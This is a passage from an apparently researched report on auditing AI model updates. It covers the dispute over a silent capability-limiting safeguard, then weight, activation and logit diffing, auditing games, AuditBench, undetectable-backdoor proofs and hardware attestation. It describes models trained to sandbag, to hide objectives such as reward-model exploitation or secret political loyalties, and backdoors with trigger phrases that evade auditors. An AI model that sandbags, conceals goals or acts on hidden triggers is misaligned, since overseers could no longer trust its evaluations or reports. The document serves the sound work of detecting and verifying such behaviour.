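The reaction was fast and mostly hostile. Goldman (2026) reports several responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model.

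Lambert accepted Anthropic's point that few users would be affected, but wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he was concerned about the small group who help AI spread and help people understand it. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Outsiders could discuss the safeguard only because Anthropic announced it, so they can't rule out that Anthropic had used similar interventions before without announcing them.

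On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic said that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice. This addressed the objection to secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

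Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and added a changelog. According to the entry, the safeguards now trigger a fallback to an Opus model and are "no longer different in nature" from Fable's other safeguards. The entry omits that the earlier safeguards were invisible to users. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models that had the earlier safeguards. The footnote was in a section on the risk that its model might undermine research at other AI developers. A later section still describes the original measure as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Readers need the original wording to see what changed, and it survives because several writers copied it within a day.

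The visible version also behaves differently across products. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers the flagged request and the user sees a notice. The API by default blocks the request and returns a refusal category, although customers can opt in to a fallback. A tester who counts refusals through the API would therefore find more than an app user would with the same model and prompts.

### The cost in false positives

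In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained why it originally made the safeguard invisible. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Making the safeguard visible meant giving up some of that precision, and a spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

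It is unclear how many more requests are affected, because Anthropic's revised section says that most AI research should be unaffected but gives no traffic estimate to replace the 0.03%. One reader commented under the essay on silent safeguards that Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while they were checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. They said the work was so good that they wouldn't have known without the notice. This single anecdote suggests that the visible safeguard can catch harmless work and that users can fail to notice a weaker model.

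Fable's other visible safeguards suggest how much a cautious developer may block. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives. Understanding AI reported that on 10 June Fable handed the question "What is protein?" over to Opus, though the question soon got a normal answer. The biology safeguard was deliberately broad, so these examples don't show how much the safeguard for LLM development affects harmless requests.

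Testers can count fallbacks when they are visible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic found that Fable fell back to Opus in 20.9% of trials. Fable scored 84.3%, between Opus 4.8 at 82.7% and Mythos 5 at 88.0%. Outside testers also had to separate Fable's answers from fallbacks. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, and that its standing across benchmarks dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. If the safeguard had been silent, testers would have published a single score without knowing that it combined full-strength and weakened answers.

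### Could outsiders have found it?

If Anthropic had not disclosed the safeguard, a tester would have needed about 3/0.0003 = 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, by the same arithmetic as for zero cases in a thousand prompts. With 1,000 tokens of output each, these requests would have cost about $500 at Fable's launch price, plus a smaller charge for input. That cost is modest, but the requests would have to be a random sample of all Fable's traffic, which only Anthropic has. The affected requests were also concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, about 30% of requests from the affected ones would have triggered the safeguard, while nearly all other customers could have sent 10,000 requests without triggering it.

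If a change affects 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 10,000 answers would include about three affected ones, and the tester wouldn't know which they were. Comparing averages wouldn't be feasible either. By the ε² rule, the required sample grows with the inverse square of the affected share, so the tester would need about 11 million times as many answers as if the same change affected every request.

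Targeted prompts are far more efficient. A tester who suspected this safeguard could write requests about training pipelines and might trigger it within a few attempts. The tester would still have to recognise a weakened answer, which is hard because any model sometimes does poor work. If the safeguard cut the success rate on such tasks from 80% to 60%, detecting the difference would take about 80 tasks with the safeguard and 80 without it.

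The tester has no obvious way to get the 80 without it. Fable had the safeguard from its first day, so no earlier version could serve as a baseline. Mythos 5 has the same weights, but few people could use it, and Anthropic said only that it had lifted the safeguards "in some areas". The tester could instead set the same programming problem twice, once as part of training a language model and once as part of, say, a weather forecasting system. If the two versions were equally difficult and Fable did worse only when the problem mentioned language models, that would be good evidence of a hidden safeguard. Nobody is likely to run this test without a specific suspicion.

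Other approaches look weaker. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the answers of full-precision models from those of their 8-bit copies, but they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same setup was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, so a secret switch to another company's model would be much easier to recognise than a slight weakening of the same one. Asking the model is also unreliable, since fewer than 5% of the answers were right when the researchers asked models about their own size or precision. Log probabilities might have helped, but Anthropic's API didn't offer them when the researchers surveyed providers in March 2025.

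A clumsy intervention would be easier to spot. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which users might well have noticed. It says the launched version did not increase the model's apparent distress, the symptom it had tracked since those failures.

### The argument over silence

The best argument for a silent safeguard is that visible refusals help attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that improves an attack prompt step by step according to whether a classifier flags it. Visible refusals let the attacker see whether each attempt worked. If the model only performs a little worse, the attacker has to test whether the safeguard was triggered, which takes about 80 tasks for each version of the prompt in the example above. This also supports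 Anthropic's claim about precision, because a classifier can have narrower limits if those limits are hard to find.

The essay's author criticizes the policy but tries to make the best case for it, and is puzzled that Anthropic didn't then use silent safeguards for cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. In the comments, one reader argued that China would need only a few hours to learn the pattern and would then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted this, because an attacker who has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare it with. The second reader is probably right about a casual attacker, but a well-funded laboratory can afford many batches of 80 tasks and may have engineers who can judge the answers themselves.

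Honest users can't see a silent safeguard either, so they can't report its false positives. The developer then loses the complaints that would help it correct the classifier, and much of its incentive to correct it. The developer could also extend the safeguard to more subjects, and users who noticed a decline wouldn't know whether the safeguard or an ordinary fault had caused it. The author's friends in safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and were very reluctant to use Fable.

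Most of their suspicions would have been wrong. If 5% of Fable's answers disappoint for ordinary reasons and every weakened answer also disappoints, the safeguard accounts for only about 0.6% of all disappointing answers. The share would be much higher for someone building training infrastructure, and no user could work out their own share. Only Anthropic could check its main argument for silence, which was that the safeguard would be narrow. When fallbacks are visible, customers can at least count the fallbacks they receive and pool the results.

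### Pledges and system specifications

Developers publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's version, Claude's constitution, tells Claude to help as well as it can or else be open about where it is falling short. In *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the research organisation Forethought argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly steered Claude against this instruction without any change to the constitution or the training. A developer could use the same technique to make an honest model less honest on one sensitive question, or make it favour a government. It could apply the change only to members of one political party or even to one person, and governments might press it to do so.

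Forethought proposes that developers pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers under particular conditions. Employees who discovered a breach could then reasonably blow the whistle. Forethought also proposes replacing model specs with system specs, which would cover everything that shapes an answer, including classifiers and prompts. Alternatively, a developer could state that its existing spec applies to every deployment as well as to the model.

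A pledge that only banned undisclosed interventions would not have ruled out the Fable safeguard, because Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the system card. Forethought would therefore also require developers to disclose conditional interventions prominently. A stricter pledge would require a notice each time an intervention affects an answer, which is how Fable's safeguards now work.

A system spec would give outsiders more claims they could refute, such as a statement that every flagged request produces a notice. But testers still couldn't rule out altered answers for groups they don't belong to. Whistleblowers could reveal some of these changes, if someone who knows about an intervention also recognises it as a breach and is willing to speak. Forethought calls the protection from voluntary pledges "rather weak" and thinks third-party verification should probably follow. Verifiers would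 need evidence that customers don't have, such as the developer's internal logs of which interventions ran on which requests, or hardware attestations tied to individual answers.

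## Comparing the weights of two versions

Suppose an auditor has only the weights of versions 2.0 and 2.1, either published or supplied by the developer. The auditor can subtract one set from the other to see how the weights changed, rather than infer a change from samples of answers, but it is hard to work out what the change in weights does.

### Identity, size and rank

The auditor can start by computing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the files are identical. That confirms a claim that the weights haven't changed.

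Different hashes don't prove that two versions behave differently. The developer may have saved the same weights in another file format. Two networks can also have different weights and still give the same output for every input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that anyone can convert a network into an equivalent one with different weights, a similar size and one extra layer.

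If the developer made 2.1 by fine-tuning 2.0, subtracting one set of weights from the other also shows where the model changed. For example, if the claim "we retrained only the last ten layers" is true, the difference should be exactly zero for every earlier layer.

The rank of the difference can test a claim about method, such as "we merged a rank-8 adapter", meaning a LoRA update added into the weights. A layer of 4096 × 4096 weights has 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 change to it is the product of two thin matrices:

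> ΔW = W(2.1) − W(2.0) = B · A, where B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096

A rank-8 update to a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix takes only 2 × 4096 × 8 = 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the difference between the two versions' weights (ΔW) into simple patterns and gives the strength of each. Each layer should have at most eight patterns after a rank-8 merge, and typically thousands after ordinary fine-tuning.

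Rounding complicates the count. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the available values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Adding the adapter and rounding the result leaves an error of up to 0.00006 in each weight. These errors are essentially random, so even if the developer truthfully reports merging a rank-8 adapter, the difference between the two versions contains thousands of patterns. If the adapter moves a typical weight by 0.0001, its eight patterns have strengths of around 0.14, while the strongest pattern due to rounding is only about 0.0045, so the auditor would see eight strong patterns and thousands of very weak ones. But if the adapter moves most weights by much less than 0.00006, rounding erases most of the change, and the auditor may be unable to confirm a true claim.

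Finding twenty strong patterns in one layer would refute the claim. Finding eight would support it but not prove it, since a developer could fine-tune all the weights and keep only the eight strongest patterns in the resulting change. A better check is to ask for the adapter, add it to 2.0 and see whether the sum matches 2.1. Even if it does, the auditor would know only how the developer changed the weights, not whether the adapter made the model refuse cyberattack requests or praise its maker.

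### Small differences with large effects

A tiny edit to a model's weights can have a large effect on its behaviour, so the size of the difference is not a reliable measure of how much the behaviour changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made thousands of fine-tuned models using rank-1 LoRA, the smallest rank possible. In a 4096 × 4096 layer, a rank-1 change has 8,192 parameters, about 0.05% as many as the layer itself. One of their Qwen models answers normally unless the user's message begins "Your SEP code is 432", which makes it work basketball references into its answer. With that opening, when asked whether language models are smart, it compares them to star players in the NBA.

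The rank would be the same if the model responded to the code by writing insecure software. A large difference can also be harmless, as with twin networks that behave identically. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also cautions against inferring causes from the size of a weight difference. It reports that a statistic computed on a model's early layers can reveal a hidden trigger, yet editing those layers doesn't remove it. To learn what an update does, the auditor has to interpret the difference as well as measure it.

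### Differences in activations

One approach is to run both versions on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use 10,000 random web texts. At a middle layer, they average the difference at each of the first five tokens:

> δⱼ = average over texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)]

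where hⱼ is the activation at token j. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference reflects something that training added to the model's processing of any text.

The researchers translate δ into words in two ways. They insert it into the model's activations during a dummy prompt and list the tokens the model then predicts. They also use it as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answers an unrelated question. They tried this on a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to express a love of cats. When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

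They tested the method on 33 model organisms. An agent built on GPT-5 received the activation results, could ask both versions five questions, and had to say what the fine-tuning was about. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent identified the finer details 30% of the time, compared with 1% for the second.

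Minder and colleagues treat these figures mainly as a warning about the organisms, though the figures look like strong support for white-box comparison. Every training example for such a model shares one subject, such as a false method of baking cakes. The model can do slightly better in training by always representing that subject, even when processing unrelated text. When the researchers removed this constant component, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two of the three models also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the component came from overfitting.

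A commercial update, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, rarely has a single subject. Minder and colleagues imitated a broader update by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, none of the agents could reliably name even the broad subject. Chat-style fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

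In another test they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the raw model from before its chat training. The difference then included all of the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, yet the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as before. This is impressive, but it should worry an auditor checking whether a developer has disclosed every change, because the method picks out the most prominent change and can miss a much broader one.

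### Counting the tokens an update favours

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead of their activations. Logits are the token scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. For each token v and each piece of preceding text x, they compute

> Δᵥ(x) = logitᵥ(x, fine-tuned) − logitᵥ(x, original)

With their suggested settings, the method works as follows:

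1. Run both versions on 1,000 random web texts and record all the logits at the first 30 positions, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, pick the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most.
3. Count how often each token was picked across all the contexts, and keep the 100 most frequent.

The result resembles a list of keywords for the fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher score than the earlier version does, even when processing an article about tax. The score is still far too low for the word to appear in an answer, so a tester who sees only the text would miss the change.

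Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every mixture tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning text. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Other researchers had trained this model to hold false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then to conceal those beliefs. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" appeared because the model believed that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it is unsuitable, and "Kotlin" appeared because of a belief about that programming language.

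The researchers already had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would know only that the update had something to do with chocolate. An auditor who ran only English text could also have missed a bias about colour words in Spanish answers, which showed up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Up to two-thirds of the biases left no recognisable token in the main token list, so a harmless-looking list is poor evidence that nothing else changed.

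Diff Mining needs the full set of logits from both versions and a shared tokenizer, but not the weights, so a developer could permit the test without handing over any files. Full log probabilities would also work, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same number from every token in a context, which doesn't change which tokens rose the most. The 5 to 20 log probabilities that some APIs return are not enough, because most of the favoured tokens are too unlikely to be among them.

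### Features that only one model has

An auditor can't subtract the weights if the developer has replaced the model with one of a different size or design, as Together AI did when it redirected a Mistral model's name to Ministral. Crosscoders can compare such models. A crosscoder is a small network trained to rebuild the activations of two models, A and B, from one shared dictionary of features. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ in each model's activations, and the relative lengths of the two directions show which model uses it:

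> Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(A)‖ / (‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖)

A value near 1 means that only A has the feature, a value near 0 means that only B has it, and 0.5 means that they share it. Crosscoders tend to learn shared features more readily, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the error for both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. They trained their version on 100 million pairs of activations.

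Researchers comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the Communist Party feature and a more truthful answer when they reversed it. They had expected political features because of earlier research. When they compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model, they also found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they hadn't been looking for. Strengthening it made gpt-oss-20b refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

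Most of the features that appeared to belong to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, while the narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending appeared in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using crosscoders as a first screen and testing every finding by other means.

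They suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update before release. But they report that their method struggled in preliminary experiments when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other, which is the usual relationship between two versions of a product. Other researchers have had some success using crosscoders on such pairs, so the approach may still work for ordinary updates. However, the most striking results from model diffing come from comparing separate models rather than versions of the same one.

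### Adapters that describe an update in words

Goel and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. They created 4,760 models, each with a favourite topic hidden behind a trigger phrase, then trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. When they add the adapter to a model and ask "What topic were you trained on?", the model should name its hidden topic.

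On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 for the same question without the adapter. The adapter didn't need to be given the trigger, and its answers still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible space character instead of a numerical code.

The same adapter scored 1.25 on models trained on news stories, where the task was to recover the headline behind the stories. An adapter trained for that task scored 4.22 on it, but 1.22 on the hidden topics. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what sort of change to expect before choosing an adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger instead of the topic, but these adapters gave no right answers in 100 tests on each of five models. The researchers suspect that finding a trigger is inherently harder. If a program answers "yes" to one secret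 password, anyone reading its code can see that it can answer "yes", but if it stores only a hash of the password, they can't see what to type.

In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) tried to make these adapters work on a wider range of models. They averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models to create a third, which shows some of the behaviour of both, and used it as an extra training example. This takes almost no compute compared with fine-tuning another model. On AuditBench, a set of models trained to hide their behaviour, the share of answers that correctly named the behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points. This was a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. The gain was under half a percentage point on the group of models where the adapters did worst.

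An adapter of this kind works only with models fine-tuned from one base model. Building one for a commercial model would require the model's weights and hundreds of fine-tuned copies with known behaviours, so the developer would most likely be the one to build it. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that an adapter could certify fine-tuned models while remaining proprietary, but outsiders would then have to trust the adapter instead of the release note.

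### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known one in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. The 52 biases in the Diff Mining test come from this game. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Goel and colleagues point out that the teams weren't allowed to use the model from before the fine-tuning. The result therefore shows what auditors can do with one version, and they might do better with both.

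*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder game with a worse outcome, in which auditors tried to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on evaluations. Sandbagging matters for a claim that an update has made a model no more dangerous, because it could be the reason for low scores on dangerous tasks. A red team fine-tuned five models. Two were sandbaggers that did badly unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

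The blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three decoys as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Reading transcripts failed largely because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in the activations, did better and flagged one sandbagger on many tasks. But the decoys' double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team didn't know which results to trust.

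In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models, and it got two out of five right. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. An auditor checking an update may not need that proof, and could train both versions on the same demonstration and compare their scores to see whether the ability itself had changed. That requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, and nobody has shown that it works on models that sandbag for reasons other than a password.

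The game involved only one blue team and a handful of models, so the scores do not estimate how often auditors fail in general. The red team also directly trained models to sandbag, which fairly imitates a dishonest developer but perhaps not an honest one whose training went wrong.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 models, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them further to avoid disclosing it. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses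 was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from many automatically written openings | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the tester supplies | 51.6% |
| Answers steered towards honesty through the model's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only text. On models trained on documents and then mildly trained not to confess, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those given the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

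White-box tools helped a lot in some cases. The agent detected the opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. In another case, models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped. The agent identified this behavior after it had the model write messages as a user, and the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic.

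AuditBench seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, whose agent did far better with access to the activations. One likely reason is that AuditBench's white-box tools examine a single model, while Minder and colleagues compared two versions. Another is that the model organisms in Minder and colleagues' study had unusually obvious traces. AuditBench is therefore weak evidence against giving auditors both sets of weights. Having the weights also helps with text-based tools, because commercial APIs often don't let a customer have the model continue raw text or write the user's turn, and anyone running the model on their own machine can do both.

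The agent also underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text without automatic help, it never did. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent would probably make better use of the same tools. But AuditBench may also overstate auditors' abilities, since its models are narrow fine-tunes too. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour which emerges more diffusely could be harder to find.

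### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better tools might close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved a limit. They consider a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by altering a few digits of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell approvals to applicants.

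Let h be a classifier from the honest training procedure and h̃ one from the company's dishonest procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

> |Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The gap is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over every such power.

Goldwasser and colleagues build two kinds of backdoor. One uses digital signatures and works with any model. The company adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, and takes over the output if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as nearly all of modern cryptography does. An auditor comparing the weights of 2.0 and 2.1 might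 notice the extra circuit, since the researchers don't try to hide it, but no efficient procedure could find even one input on which the circuit changes the output.

The other construction hides the backdoor from someone who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient test can tell these numbers from truly random ones, but they contain a secret direction, and adding that direction to any input flips the model's answer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

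This stronger result applies to a much simpler network than a language model, with one hidden layer whose weights are set at random and never trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive ordinary training. The comparison is also between two freshly trained models, whereas an auditor of an update usually has the old version as a reference.

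Of the two results, the signature result is the bigger problem for completeness claims, because it applies to any model and holds even when the updated model can be compared with the original. If "nothing else has changed" means that the model behaves the same on every other input, no efficient examination of the weights can guarantee this if the developer is trying to deceive.

### Replies to the theorem

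Later research has both extended and narrowed the theorem. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of deep networks. Its backdoored models are so close statistically to honest ones that an auditor who has the weights couldn't reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. But the backdoor only lets whoever planted it find very different inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output, which falls short of making a chatbot misbehave on command.

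*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, provided that training ends with an obfuscation step, which scrambles a program while preserving what it does. It describes backdoors that are undetectable from the weights as unlikely for arbitrary training procedures. An auditor could therefore treat obfuscated weights as grounds for refusing to certify an update. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. It also finds a limit related to obfuscation: efficient defence is impossible for types of model rich enough to support it.

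*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes some of the original team, shows that it is sometimes possible to remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it. The methods require the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, and it is hard to imagine one for open-ended conversation. Even where the methods work, they would make a model safer to use without showing whether the developer's notice was true.

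The most recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), concerns attackers who can only poison the training data. It argues that because such an attacker has to teach the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could learn the trigger by repeating the training process. If the secret rule that defines the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender succeeded when the rule was simple, and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

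However, an auditor who suspects a backdoor usually has no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko leaves open how to get them. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and a dishonest developer can do both. It provides more assurance when the developer is honest and somebody else has poisoned the training data.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* similarly distinguishes between the impossibility results, which assume an adversary who constructs the weights, and the triggers it recovers, which came from fine-tuning. According to the paper, no known published attack on a language model was designed to defeat its kind of statistic, so its method has succeeded only against attackers who weren't trying to evade it. Nobody has shown that a leading commercial model contains an undetectable backdoor, although by definition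 nobody could show this by examining the weights.

### What the weights leave out

Even a perfect reading of the weights wouldn't reveal the training data. The cat-loving Qwen model was trained on sequences of numbers, produced in a way that passed on a preference for cats. Its activations point clearly to cats, so an auditor would naturally conclude that the developer had trained it on text about cats. A release note that said "we trained this model only on numbers" would be true, but it would seem false to an auditor who relied on the weights.

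Weights don't show whether a developer intended a change either. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying and failing to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Another developer could train in the same behaviour deliberately to get past a regulator, and the two sets of weights might look alike. An investigator would need training records, internal messages or testimony to tell these cases apart.

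Comparing weights can't reveal changes to the serving system, which is separate from them. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so an auditor comparing their weights would find no difference. The auditor also can't tell from the weights whether the developer's servers are running them.

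## Attestation and cryptographic proof

A developer can let outsiders check that the model it tested is the one on its servers without giving anyone the weights. It must publish a fingerprint of each version, record the fingerprints where it can't later edit them, and tie both its test scores and the answers customers receive to the same fingerprint. Standard software is enough for the first two steps, but the third requires either special hardware or a cryptographic proof.

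### Commitments and a public log

When the developer releases version 2.0, it can publish a hash of the weights, which commits it to that exact file without revealing it. If a regulator obtains the weights two years later, it can check them against the hash.

An update may change only the serving system, so the developer should also commit to the system prompt, the classifiers, the routing rules and the inference software. Separate hashes are more useful than a single one because they show which part changed. But if the developer publishes a plain hash of its system prompt, anyone with a leaked copy can check whether the leak is exact. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the prompt before hashing it.

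A list of hashes on the developer's own website isn't enough, since the developer could edit it or show regulators and customers different lists. A transparency log is a public list that its operator can extend but can't alter without others noticing. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries:

> root = H( H(e₁, e₂), H(e₃, e₄) )

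Changing any entry in the log changes its root hash. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Outside organisations can save the root hashes and compare them, which would expose an operator who showed different logs to different people.

With a log, the developer can't rewrite the history of its versions, but nothing yet connects the log to the servers. The developer could log version 2.0 and serve something else. Let C be the commitment to a version. Outsiders need two statements they can trust:

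> test: the model with commitment C, given test set D, scored R
>
> service: the model with commitment C, given prompt x, answered y

If C is the same in both, the correspondence claim is true. If C in the service statement is the same in June as in May, the continuity claim is also true.

### Remote attestation

One way to produce these statements is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter what is inside. Someone elsewhere can then check what the TEE is running through a procedure called remote attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how it works:

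1. At launch, the hardware hashes the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. This hash is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement that the approved software should produce.
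6. The verifier checks that the signed report contains the new nonce. Without this step, a server could send May's report again in June.

How much attestation can show about an update depends on who supplies the reference value. A measurement is a string of characters that people can't interpret unless they know which software produces it. If the developer supplies the reference value, a match shows only that the server runs whatever software the developer chose. A customer can still check a continuity claim by confirming that the value stays the same, but the value gives no information about what the software does.

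If the code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can calculate the reference value. For closed code, an auditor would have to read the source, compile it and publish the result. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute service checks its machines against "internal reference values". Outsiders would have to take Google's word for what those values represent.

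### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use remote attestation and a transparency log to link a test result to a live service.

For the audit, a TEE starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. Its attestation covers the key, so the developer and the auditor know that only this TEE can read what they send. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions that it has agreed on with the regulator. The TEE runs the test, outputs one overall score, and publishes an attestation that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.

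To serve customers, another TEE downloads that attestation from the log and loads the developer's model only if its hash matches. Each user receives the answer with an attestation linking the model, prompt, answer and audit score.

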